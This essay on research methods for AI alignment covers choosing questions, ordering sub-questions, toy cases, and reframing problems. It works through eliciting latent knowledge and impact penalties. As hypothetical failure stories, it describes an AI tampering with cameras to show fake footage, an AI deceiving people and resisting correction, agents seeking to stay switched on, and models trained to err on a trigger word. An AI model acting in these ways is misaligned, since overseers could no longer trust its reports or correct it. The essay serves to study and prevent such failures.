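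Gillen thought the team succeeded fairly often in turning confusion into concrete problems, even if most of those problems led nowhere useful. Some of the skill may be hard to teach because it depends on curiosity. Soares later explained that he had let Kwa take up his side projects to try to teach him to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. Soares said the projects felt fake to Kwa.

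A researcher without strong intuitions may find it easier to start with an impossibility result, look for something in the world that seems to violate it, and ask which assumption fails there. In inverse reinforcement learning, a theorem makes the task look impossible, but people seem to do it anyway. In the shutdown problem, Thornley's theorem makes obedience look hard, but Thorstad's dog drops its snack when told. This approach won't help with a problem so vague that nobody has proved anything about it.

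### Working on the problem before the solution

A common piece of advice is to delay proposing solutions. It comes from the psychologist Norman Maier, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, popularised it among alignment researchers in a 2007 essay, *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*. In Maier's experiment, small groups role-played three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers rotated between jobs because the most capable one hated being bored, but an efficiency expert wanted each to stay in one job. Groups left to themselves started arguing about productivity and boredom. Groups that had to discuss the problem thoroughly before suggesting solutions were much more likely to find a compromise. In it, the two more capable workers rotate and the least capable stays in the easiest job, which achieves nearly all of the output gain from the expert's plan.

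Later experiments give some support to this. In *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, Reiter-Palmon and Murugavel (2018) had student teams work on a real-world problem. Teams that first spent time identifying and formulating the problem produced more original ideas and reported less conflict. *We Can Boost IQ* describes a meta-analysis of 111 studies of creativity that compared five parts of problem solving. Defining the problem, which included restating it in as many ways as possible before trying to solve it, had the largest effect, at 0.93 standard deviations compared with an average of 0.72. That figure combines very different studies, and we can't tell from it how much restating alone contributes.

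In the best-known study of problem finding, the participants made something instead of answering a question. In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago to draw a still life. Each student came to the studio alone and found 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and an antique book. He moved the ones he wanted to another table, arranged them and drew until he was satisfied. Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, says that about half the students chose quickly and seemed to know from the start what they would draw. The others spent far longer handling objects, changing the arrangement and starting again. (Sawyer also says they had an hour, but the experimenters reported setting no time limit.)

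An observer recorded how many objects each student handled before drawing, how unusual his choices were and how closely he explored them. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. The combined score for exploring the problem correlated with originality at 0.54 and with overall aesthetic value at 0.40. It correlated with craftsmanship at 0.28, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Sawyer reports that the problem finders were far more successful, and that eight of the eleven students who did the least problem finding had left art altogether.

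The study is small and correlational. The judges didn't agree very closely, and the experimenters warned against concluding that handling more objects causes originality. Perhaps students who already cared more about art explored more and stayed in the profession. *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* cites a later meta-analysis that also found a positive correlation between problem finding and creativity, but this doesn't show which causes which.

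The experimenters also measured how much of the session had passed before a drawing's final structure appeared, and found almost no correlation with originality (0.08). So delaying the choice of a question probably isn't enough if the researcher doesn't explore in the meantime. Even with a larger sample, drawings would still differ from alignment research, because critics can value a drawing for its originality, but an original question about AI may be irrelevant to making AI safe.

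### Importance and the chance of an answer

In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled asking the chemists he ate lunch with at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were working on anything else. Months later, one chemist told him that he had thought about it all summer, and that doing so had been well worthwhile even though he hadn't changed his research.

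Alignment researchers often ask themselves Hamming's question, but it is easy to forget that he considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. He said that physicists at Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no such way. The biologist Peter Medawar similarly called research "the art of the soluble". By this standard, a pre-formal problem is rarely important yet. Hamming's question can still help researchers notice that they have drifted into work they don't care about, but it won't give them a way to attack the problem they do care about.

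Choosing solvable problems may also be better for one researcher than for a field. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models questions as points on a line, where answering one question gives information about those nearby. The further a question is from existing knowledge, the harder it is to answer. Under these assumptions, researchers choose questions that are too narrow and fail too often. A more distant discovery has less immediate value but can guide later researchers as they work on the questions it skipped. This is an argument for funders to support some ambitious questions, but it doesn't help anyone find them, because the model assumes that every question is already known and has an answer.

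### Borrowing a question from a list

Researchers can also take a question from a published list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five problems and suggests experiments on each. One problem is how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody told it to avoid. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) lists problems in working out what neural networks do internally and rates them by difficulty. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 200 questions under 18 headings.

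These lists give a beginner a starting point and some background, and show that at least one experienced person thinks the question is worth asking. The difficulty ratings are useful for practice. Kwa thought someone learning a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time, and his team's problems were much too hard for that. He wished somebody had "spoon-fed" them concrete computer science problems, but recognised that this didn't fit a project whose purpose was deconfusion.

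A clearly written question may not convey why it matters. If the problem depends on a particular intuition, as Hebbar says some do, a reader who lacks that intuition may solve the written version and miss what its author cared about. Lists also favour questions that are already fairly precise, and they go out of date as people solve items or lose interest in them. A list that an AI model writes on request has most of the same limits, and may not reflect any experienced person's judgment.

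When Gillen left the project, he made himself a list with categories such as toy problems with easy kinds of self-reference, and toy environments where he would have to specify a goal that is difficult to observe. He chose them because they resembled sub-problems the team had run into, although his teammates disagreed about the relevance of some of them. He wanted to find out how good he was at this class of problem so he could better judge when to give up. A list like this may be more useful to its author than a much longer published one.

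### Which question to try first

A researcher with several questions usually starts with the easiest. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford when he wrote *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, used to finish the easy parts of a project first, then find an obstacle in the hard part that made him throw the whole plan away. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, since a part can seem hard because it is likely to fail or because it takes a long time. Steinhardt's principle is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, so a researcher should start with whatever is likely to reveal a fatal problem soonest.

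Suppose a researcher has an idea for training agents to accept shutdown, but it will work only if three sub-questions all have favorable answers. They can investigate the sub-questions in any order and will drop the idea at the first unfavorable answer. For each one, they guess the probability p of a favorable answer and the number of days t it will take to find out.

| Sub-question | p | t (days) | (1 − p)/t | ln(1/p)/t |
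|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Does the definition give sensible answers in a tiny example? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B: Is the central lemma true? | 0.4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| C: Can training make a small model satisfy the definition? | 0.8 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The researcher always pays for the first sub-question, but pays for a later one only if everything before it came out well. In the order B, A, C, the expected time is

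3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.0 days.

The order A, B, C takes 7.3 days on average, and C, A, B takes 12.96.

A simple rule finds the best order. Take two neighbouring sub-questions, i and j. Doing i first costs tᵢ + pᵢtⱼ, and doing j first costs tⱼ + pⱼtᵢ. Nothing before or after them changes when they swap places, so i should come first when

(1 − pᵢ)/tᵢ > (1 − pⱼ)/tⱼ.

This means sorting the tasks by their chance of failure per day, highest first. Steinhardt compares two tasks by the time he expects to save, which gives the same order. The argument about neighbours shows that sorting is also enough for more than two tasks, although he thought he would need to check every possible order.

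The rule above assumes that a failure becomes apparent only when the time is up, but a counterexample to a lemma might turn up at any point. Steinhardt also gives a formula for failures that occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through time t without one is then p = e^(−λt), so λ = ln(1/p)/t, and he sorts tasks by λ. This is the same rule with expected time in place of t, because a task that stops as soon as it fails has expected length (1 − p)t/ln(1/p), and dividing the chance of failure, 1 − p, by that length gives λ.

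Both formulas give the order B, A, C here, but they can disagree. One of Steinhardt's examples has an easy task with a 90 per cent chance of success that takes half an hour, and a hard task with a 40 per cent chance that takes four hours. If failures appear only at the end, the easy task should go first. If failures occur at a constant rate, the hard task should go first, because Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* calculates a rate of 0.23 per hour for it and 0.21 for the easy task. The order hardly matters in this example, since the better one saves an average of six minutes under the first assumption and less than two under the second.

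Researchers can save more time by finding a quicker test. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and recommends doing it for every part before carrying out any of them. In the shutdown example, suppose that if lemma B is false, half a day of looking for counterexamples has a two-thirds chance of revealing it. Doing this search first cuts the expected total from 7.0 days to 6.3, even though it adds half a day when the lemma is true.

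Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed. His projects were mostly in machine learning and mathematics, where a researcher can usually list a project's parts.

### Where the ranking fails

On a pre-formal problem, p is a guess. Steinhardt says that he made up the numbers in his own examples, and that in practice he sorts tasks into rough bands of probability. He was able to improve his time estimates by keeping a daily log, until they were off by about 30 per cent on average. Guesses about conceptual questions are much harder to calibrate, because few of these questions are ever clearly settled. However, the order often doesn't depend much on the guesses. B stays ahead of A unless its chance of success is above 70 per cent, and C belongs after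 A whatever its chance, because it takes so long. The orders B, A, C and A, B, C also differ by only 0.3 days, far less than the likely error in any of these estimates. The formula's useful advice is not to start with C, and the researcher could probably have seen that without it.

The arithmetic also assumes that a sub-question ends in a clear yes or no, but failing to prove a lemma doesn't show that it is false. Steinhardt similarly notes that one failed experiment may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. He wants a solid argument that an approach is doomed before he rules it out, and losing enthusiasm for it isn't enough. He once spent months on several approaches before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, although he had the evidence within a couple of weeks. Failures can also be worth more than the time they save, as some of Garrabrant's were,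 and a ranking that treats failure as the end of a project leaves out that value.

The most serious problem is that the list may be incomplete. In the shutdown example, it omits the question of whether an agent that satisfies the definition would be safe. Adding this question doesn't help much, because the researcher may know of no test that would settle it. Then t has no finite value and (1 − p)/t is zero, so the question goes to the bottom of the list, however likely its answer is to end the project. A researcher who follows the formula could put it off forever.

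Sometimes a conversation is enough to partly test a research idea. Kwa's team learned from talking to Buck mainly that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. The conversation didn't settle whether the work was relevant to alignment.

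## Working through toy cases and counterexamples

A researcher who has chosen a question may still have no way to test an answer, because the AI systems it concerns don't exist yet or are too complicated to follow. One remedy is to invent a situation small enough to work through by hand and decide what should happen in it. A good toy case keeps the feature that makes the real problem hard. If a proposed solution does something unwanted in that case, the researcher has found a counterexample without building anything. The evidence that this method helps is mostly testimony from people who use it, though readers can check the toy cases themselves.

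### Christiano's loop

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, describes how he uses counterexamples. He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes an algorithm for training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned or can't compete with AIs trained in the usual way. If he finds one, he repairs or replaces the algorithm and tries again.

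Christiano is looking for an algorithm that works in the worst case, so one plausible story of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it, even if that story is unlikely. This standard is very hard to meet, but it lets him work quickly, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice.

One of his starting points is an AI that has learned to predict what its cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. But the AI may understand the world better than the raters do. It could find a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show people fake footage, which can look better than any future the AI could really bring about.

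The next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. In Christiano's failure story, the AI found its model of the world through an enormous search that nobody can divide into pieces small enough for an assistant to check. The model may predict what is happening on a computer that no camera records, but the assistants have no access to that prediction.

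A third proposal, imitative generalisation, is to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make the same predictions themselves. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the camera data off the simulation. People could predict the video from a description of the atoms. But the description needn't include which atoms make up a person, because that would make it longer without improving any prediction.

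This story turned out to be inconsistent because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then replaced the atoms with less detailed concepts that are still alien to people, and the original difficulty came back. Checking the story had shown him that the difficulty came from the mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, and that the atoms were incidental.

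When Christiano can't think of a new algorithm, he adds detail to the old failure stories to see whether they contradict anything he knows. If they don't, he tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case. He would also count that as a kind of success, because it would identify the assumptions that any working approach needs. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

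### The steps inside the loop

"Propose an algorithm" is not much help to someone who has no idea what to propose. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at ARC, wrote a more detailed account based on long conversations with him. Xu describes four modes of work:

1. Decide what you want to happen in real cases.
2. Translate that into cases simple enough to write down completely.
3. State a general algorithm that does what you want in the simple cases.
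4. Look for a case where the algorithm does something you don't want.

In practice he switches between these modes every day or two. The first mode is mostly asking what success would look like in one situation after another. For example, what should an AI report if it models the world as a physics simulation, or as a set of logical sentences? The researcher can stay unsure about most situations as long as a few are very clear. Xu recalls a small breakthrough when he and Christiano found an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, because they then knew exactly what they wanted in at least one case.

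He also recommends taking a few "potshots" at the real problem before simplifying it, such as training a model to imitate what a person would say and hoping that it generalises well. The problem may turn out to be easy. If it isn't, how a naive algorithm fails gives some idea of where the difficulty lies.

Simple cases should be more precise than ordinary examples. "Some pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" is too vague to calculate with. Xu would rather define a thousand-bit sequence, specify the probability distribution it comes from, and call it a dog if its first 50 bits are all 1. The sequence is less realistic than a photograph, but a researcher can work out exactly what an algorithm does with it.

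A precise case also lets the researcher check whether their wishes are consistent. Let f(a) be what they want the AI to report about a statement a. They might adopt the rule f(a AND b) = f(a) AND f(b), with similar rules for OR and NOT. Since "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", the rules should give the same answer for both. If the answers differ, the researcher may have found an impossibility result. Xu would then return to the real situation and ask what the simple case leaves out, since people often solve practical instances of problems that are intractable in general.

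The fourth mode is usually the easiest because both the algorithm and the wish are precise by then. Xu still advises against rejecting an algorithm on a vague feeling that it is broken, because researchers often learn the most from working out exactly why it fails.

### A diamond and two cameras

Xu's own examples come from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu described the problem in an ARC report in December 2021. In their scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the footage looks fine, but the AI may have predicted the theft while predicting the footage. The owner wants to train a "reporter" that uses the AI's internal knowledge to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

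Two different reporters could do well in training. A direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so rewarding answers that people judge to be correct doesn't favour the translator.

Xu reduces the situation to a few true-or-false variables. Let d mean that the diamond is present, and let hx and hy mean that someone has hacked cameras x and y. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked that camera:

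x = d OR hx
y = d OR hy

The reporter should answer d. An obvious alternative is to say that the diamond is present when both cameras show it. Expanding the formula gives

x AND y = (d OR hx) AND (d OR hy) = d OR (hx AND hy).

Xu also asks about a more cautious reporter, which says that the diamond is present only if it is there and nobody has hacked either camera. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the possibilities are:

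| d | hx | hy | x AND y | d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The entries in bold differ from d. "x AND y" is wrong in only one of the eight rows and the cautious reporter in three, but "x AND y" is much more dangerous. Its one mistake is to say that the diamond is safe when it has gone and someone has hacked both cameras. This may very rarely happen by chance, but an AI rewarded for making the reporter say "yes" has a reason to bring it about. The cautious reporter never says that a missing diamond is present. Whether its false alarms are acceptable depends on what the owner wants, which the formulas don't specify, so the researcher has to return to Xu's first mode.

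All three answers agree when nobody has hacked a camera, so training examples from ordinary days can't separate them. Examples with one hacked camera expose the cautious reporter but not "x AND y".

To see how the third and fourth modes work, suppose a researcher proposes the rule "report the variable that affects both cameras". This picks out d, because each hacking variable affects only one camera. The rule still works under one of Xu's complications, in which each camera has its own obstruction (ox or oy) that can block its view, so that x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx and likewise for y. "x AND y" then gives the wrong answer in 11 of the 32 possible cases, but d is still the only variable that affects both cameras.

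Now suppose that one intrusion into the security system controls both cameras, so hx = hy = h. Then

x = y = d OR h.

Swapping d and h leaves the formula unchanged. A procedure that uses only the formula, and not the variables' names, must therefore treat them alike. It can return an expression symmetric in the two, such as "d OR h", which is what the cameras show, but it can't return d alone. Improving the rule won't help as long as this formula is its only input.

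People can tell a diamond from a hacked camera, so the real situation must contain something that the formula leaves out. For instance, the diamond was there yesterday, and someone has to act to hack a camera. A researcher could add time to the toy case, or a scale under the diamond with the reading z = d OR hz. With the scale, d affects three sensors and h only two. But an intruder who controls all three sensors restores the symmetry, so adding sensors doesn't solve the problem in the worst case.

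### Building up from solved cases

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes large mathematical problems as being solved in much the same way, often by several people over years or decades. Someone solves a simple model case with some method, tries the method on the full problem and fails, but extends it to a few more cases. Eventually people notice that every solved case has some property P, and they conjecture that all cases have it. Then they find counterexamples, take the simplest one, and try to solve it without P, perhaps with a method from another field.

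After many rounds, researchers may have two families of methods that each handle a different kind of case. Someone then conjectures that every case belongs to one of these kinds, which reduces the original problem to proving that conjecture. The process may repeat until one key statement remains and a new method settles it. Tao offers this as a typical storyline but doesn't say how often people reach the end. In the camera example, P is the property that only the diamond affects both cameras, and the single intrusion is the simplest counterexample.

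In alignment, the first solved case often involves a crude agent. Jeremy Gillen, on the MIRI team, worked through a sequence of patches to an agent whose model of the world is a Bayes net, a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others. Each patch addressed a flaw in the previous version. Such a sequence might start with an agent whose goal is to make the "camera shows diamond" variable true. The agent will tamper with the camera, so the designer attaches the goal to the "diamond present" variable instead. Then the agent learns a better model with no such variable, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, and the designer has to add a way to translate the goal into the new model.

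A sequence like this gives the researcher something definite to do each day, and each version shows why the next needs an extra part. But the sequence may degenerate into a pile of special-case fixes. Garrabrant avoided this by finding the one property behind both of his tests. Xu similarly advises researchers who notice they have handled two cases differently to either define the difference exactly and split the problem in two, or find out how the two treatments are actually the same.

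### Assuming part of the difficulty away

A researcher can also give the solution more to work with instead of making the situation smaller. Alex Turner calls this relaxing the problem. He takes the simplest version that still confuses him, makes many simplifying assumptions while keeping some of the difficulty, and solves what is left. The usual precedent is chess, where Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power. A practical program beat the world champion 47 years later. Someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is probably confused about what the problem is.

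In 2018 Turner was trying to define "impact" so that designers could train an AI not to have too much of it. He had just published an argument that no clean definition was possible. If the AI must prevent every side effect, it will interfere with people who are about to break a vase, but if it is responsible only for effects that are its own fault, it can get people to break vases in ways that don't technically count as its fault.

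Turner stood at a whiteboard for an hour. Assuming unlimited computing power didn't help, and neither did giving the AI a perfect model of the world. Then he assumed that he could write down exactly what people value. The answer now seemed almost trivial, because a harmful impact is one that reduces how well those values can still be achieved. Nobody can write down what people value, so he removed the assumption by penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve a whole range of goals. In a simplified form, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

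Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do at goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Spending all its money on red dice makes an agent better placed to collect dice and worse placed to become a great juggler, and both changes add to the penalty.

In 2019, Turner wanted to know why agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as money or staying switched on. After failing to understand the general case, he again turned to small cases. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a junction that leads to two others, and it cares only about where it ends up. If each final state is equally likely to be the best for its goal, it will go right for two-thirds of goals. Turner and his colleagues developed this reasoning into general theorems, which they presented at a major machine-learning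 conference in 2021.

These are Turner's accounts of his own successes, and he says he tidied up the first one. He needed weeks to believe in the penalty and longer to understand it, and he later acknowledged it had loopholes. He also warns that relaxation doesn't work on a problem that isn't well posed, such as free will. That rules out many pre-formal problems, but not all, since Turner didn't know what impact meant when he began.

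### When the toy case leaves out the hard part

The vase had helped Turner get started, but he later thought it had also misled him, because it made him think about damage to objects when what mattered was what people could still achieve. *Toy problems* quotes a similar warning about teaching from the statistician Charles Geyer, who says readers may draw false conclusions from a toy problem unless somebody takes great care to point out which of its features are like real applications and which aren't.

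The camera formulas also simplify the problem by including a labelled variable for the diamond, d. In a real neural network, nobody has labelled the variables, and there may be none that corresponds to a diamond. A researcher could find a rule that picks out d in every such formula and still not know what to do when the AI's concepts differ from ours. Toy cases are therefore much better for refuting a proposal than for supporting one.

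Christiano considers a related objection, that no neural network will learn to simulate atoms or derive conclusions from a fixed list of axioms. He expects the thinking of powerful systems to be complicated, but to include steps that resemble these simple procedures. He doubts that an alignment technique that fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking, since he has seen no technique that relies on complexity to succeed. In the comments on his essay, one reader raised the opposite worry, that solutions would work on toy models but fail in practice. Christiano's answer, in the essay itself, is to start with the simple cases and then move on to harder ones. This is reasonable only if the researcher does move on, and nothing in a toy case shows when to do so.

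Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, liked the general approach but doubted that he could follow it himself, because he thought he could tell the same failure story about every algorithm. In that story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule does something terrible when the overlooked one occurs. Since nobody can anticipate everything, the story is always plausible, and the loop would reject every algorithm.

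Christiano replied that this is roughly where he begins. He then asks what the AI learned, why it behaved well in training and why it would go on to kill people. He also tries to refute the story, for example by showing that training would have favoured some other model that fits the data better. Sometimes the details contradict each other and he withdraws the story. If the story still holds up after enough rounds, he accepts it. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Shah said he couldn't reproduce that judgment, though he wasn't assessing how good the method was.

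I think Christiano's reply successfully defends the method as a way for him to work, but not as a test that any two people would apply in the same way. His own history illustrates the problem. By 2016 he was already discussing a hard case for his main proposal at the time, in which people who know only one of two languages have to supervise a translation between them. As late as mid-2017 he thought the proposal might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He already had the counterexample in 2016, but he had to work through many others before he saw clearly what safety required.

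When asked for precedents, Christiano pointed to cryptography, which began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually developed exact definitions. Wei Dai, who has long worked on both subjects, asked why the comparison didn't make him more pessimistic, since systems that cryptographers have proved secure often go wrong. Christiano expected that in most such cases theorists could already have described an attack the proof didn't cover. If so, the lesson for alignment is to keep looking for failures outside the toy case even after proving that a method works in it.

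### What became of ELK

ARC opened its process to everyone in early 2022 by offering prizes for ELK proposals. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but none of them solved the problem. The contest still showed that a good toy case lets outsiders contribute, since they could understand the diamond and the vault without years of background.

ARC then changed its approach. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu began to develop a theory of heuristic arguments, which explain why something is probably true without proving it. Such an argument assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose that the diamond is present half the time and that hackers control each camera, independently, 10 per cent of the time. Each camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.55. If we treat the cameras as unrelated,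 both show one with probability 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. Once we notice that d affects both, the estimate becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.505.

So the diamond explains nearly all of the agreement between the cameras. ARC hoped to find similar explanations for neural networks' behaviour and use them to raise an alarm. If the cameras usually agree because there is a diamond, but today agree for some other reason, the owner should be suspicious even if the footage looks perfect. This approach checks whether the AI's prediction has its usual cause instead of asking what the AI knows, so nobody has to find the variable that means "diamond". However, an unusual cause may be harmless, and the approach still depends on finding the explanation.

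Finding it has proved hard, and researchers have moved to smaller cases again. One of ARC's methods, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, spreads and more complicated statistical relationships through a network, layer by layer. *How To Choose A Subproblem* uses it as an example of how to simplify a research problem. A researcher can track only the averages, or apply the full method to a simpler network than the transformers behind today's language models. Either version is easier, but tracking only the averages would miss the connection between the two cameras, so a researcher has to know what each simplification leaves out.

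Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) studied ELK experimentally. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple probes to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. These results are encouraging for cases where the model's knowledge is easy to read and people have truthful examples to train on. They don't address the worst case, in which the AI's concepts may not match ours and the probe may learn to report what people would believe.

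Christiano left ARC for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. By late 2025, ARC had narrowed its focus to estimating a network's average behaviour from its internal structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of compute. In January 2026 it published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, some of which it could not yet fully explain, and invited others to try. Frontier language models are many millions of times larger. The original, worst-case form of ELK remains unsolved, and nobody has shown that it is impossible.

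## Changing the formalism or borrowing from another field

In the camera example, no rule could pick out the diamond once a single intruder controlled both cameras, so the researcher had to describe the situation differently. Reframing means restating a problem in another formalism or in another field's concepts. The evidence on reframing includes mathematics that readers can check, experiments on neural networks, and psychology experiments in which students solve short puzzles.

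To reframe a problem, a researcher first identifies an assumption that the current formalism requires. They then look for a formalism without that assumption, translate the cases they already understand into it, and check that it lets them answer a question they couldn't answer with the old one. Thornley did this when he dropped the assumption of complete preferences in the shutdown problem, and Garrabrant did it when he treated probabilities as market prices. Garrabrant's later work on causality shows every step.

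### What causal graphs take for granted

Judea Pearl's theory of causation represents a situation as a graph, with variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects. Given statistics about the variables, one can often infer which way some of the arrows point, and so which variables come first. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objected that somebody has to choose the variables before the method can start. Even correct reasoning may then start from the wrong variables. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant called relying on this choice "cheating", because the method uses more than the statistics.

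Causal graphs handle variables that are exact functions of others badly, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of including every variable that anyone could define. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a gas. Let X be the energies of all its particles, Y their average (which fixes the temperature), and Z the reading of a slightly noisy thermometer. Once we know Y, learning X doesn't help us predict Z. Nor does learning Y once we know X, because X determines Y. In a causal graph, these two facts would together imply that Z is independent of X and Y, but the reading does depend on the temperature, so no causal graph has exactly the right independences.

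Garrabrant cared about this because of agents. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 interview, he and Daniel Filan discuss a Go player who predicts what a move will lead to and then plays it. If the prediction is a simplified version of what actually happens, it seems natural to draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction. Adding arrows from the prediction to the move and from the move to the outcome makes a loop, which Pearl's graphs don't allow. Garrabrant had spent at least three years on such loops. He suspected that they came from confusing a variable with a simplified copy of it, and decided to "throw all the graphs away".

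### Working out what comes first

Garrabrant starts with a finite set of possible situations. A partition divides the set into parts that don't overlap, so it works like a question with several possible answers. A factorisation is a collection of non-trivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one situation. For example, rank and file together form a factorisation of the 64 squares of a chessboard.

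The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that is enough to determine X. On the chessboard, the history of "is this square in the left half?" contains only the file. The history of the square's colour contains both rank and file, since neither settles the colour alone. Two further definitions follow:

- X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
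- X is strictly before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y) and h(Y) has at least one factor more.

Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. He also proved a version for variables that are independent once a third is known. A researcher can therefore observe which variables are independent and look for what is true of every factored set that could explain those independences.

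Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

A graph with an arrow from X to Y fits these numbers, and so does one with an arrow from Y to X. But now let Z = X XOR Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ. Z is 1 with probability 0.1 whichever value X has, so X and Z are independent. If this independence is no accident, X must come before Y:

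1. Because X and Z are independent, h(X) and h(Z) have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z).
3. None of them is in h(Z), so h(X) is contained in h(Y).
4. The same argument with X and Z swapped shows that h(Z) is contained in h(Y).
5. Z isn't constant, so h(Z) has at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

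One situation that fits is a message X, random noise Z that sometimes flips it, and a received signal Y.

The independence could be an accident, though. If X were a fair coin, Y would also be fair and independent of Z. The same argument would then put Y before X, which is a contradiction. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption, that independences aren't coincidences.

"Before" also has an unusual meaning here. One variable comes before another if it depends on fewer basic facts. If Bob opens ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them, Alice's knowledge comes before Bob's, although she got it later. Garrabrant considers this useful for deciding which concepts are natural. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. By his definition, colour and number are more basic than whether the symbol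 is bleen.

In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to turn any causal graph into a factored space with the same independences. They also proved a theorem that includes the main result about independence in graphs as a special case. The new version also handles the gas and the thermometer. The XOR example is weaker evidence of novelty, because they mention another method that infers causes from the independence of functions of variables, although that method works only for two binary variables.

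The reframing succeeded as mathematics but has helped less with the problem about agents. The 2021 paper discusses agents only in a final section, which Garrabrant describes as much more speculative than the rest, and the 2024 paper mentions applications to neural networks without developing them.

### Computational mechanics

Instead of building a new formalism, as Garrabrant did, a researcher can borrow one. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, began with the question of how well anyone can predict a chaotic system. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used it to predict what they would find inside a transformer.

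Suppose a process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and an observer doesn't know where in the cycle it started. After seeing "01", the observer knows the random bit is next. After seeing "10", the observer knows that the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. In both cases the next bit is 0 half the time. But the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even though they give the same prediction for the next bit.

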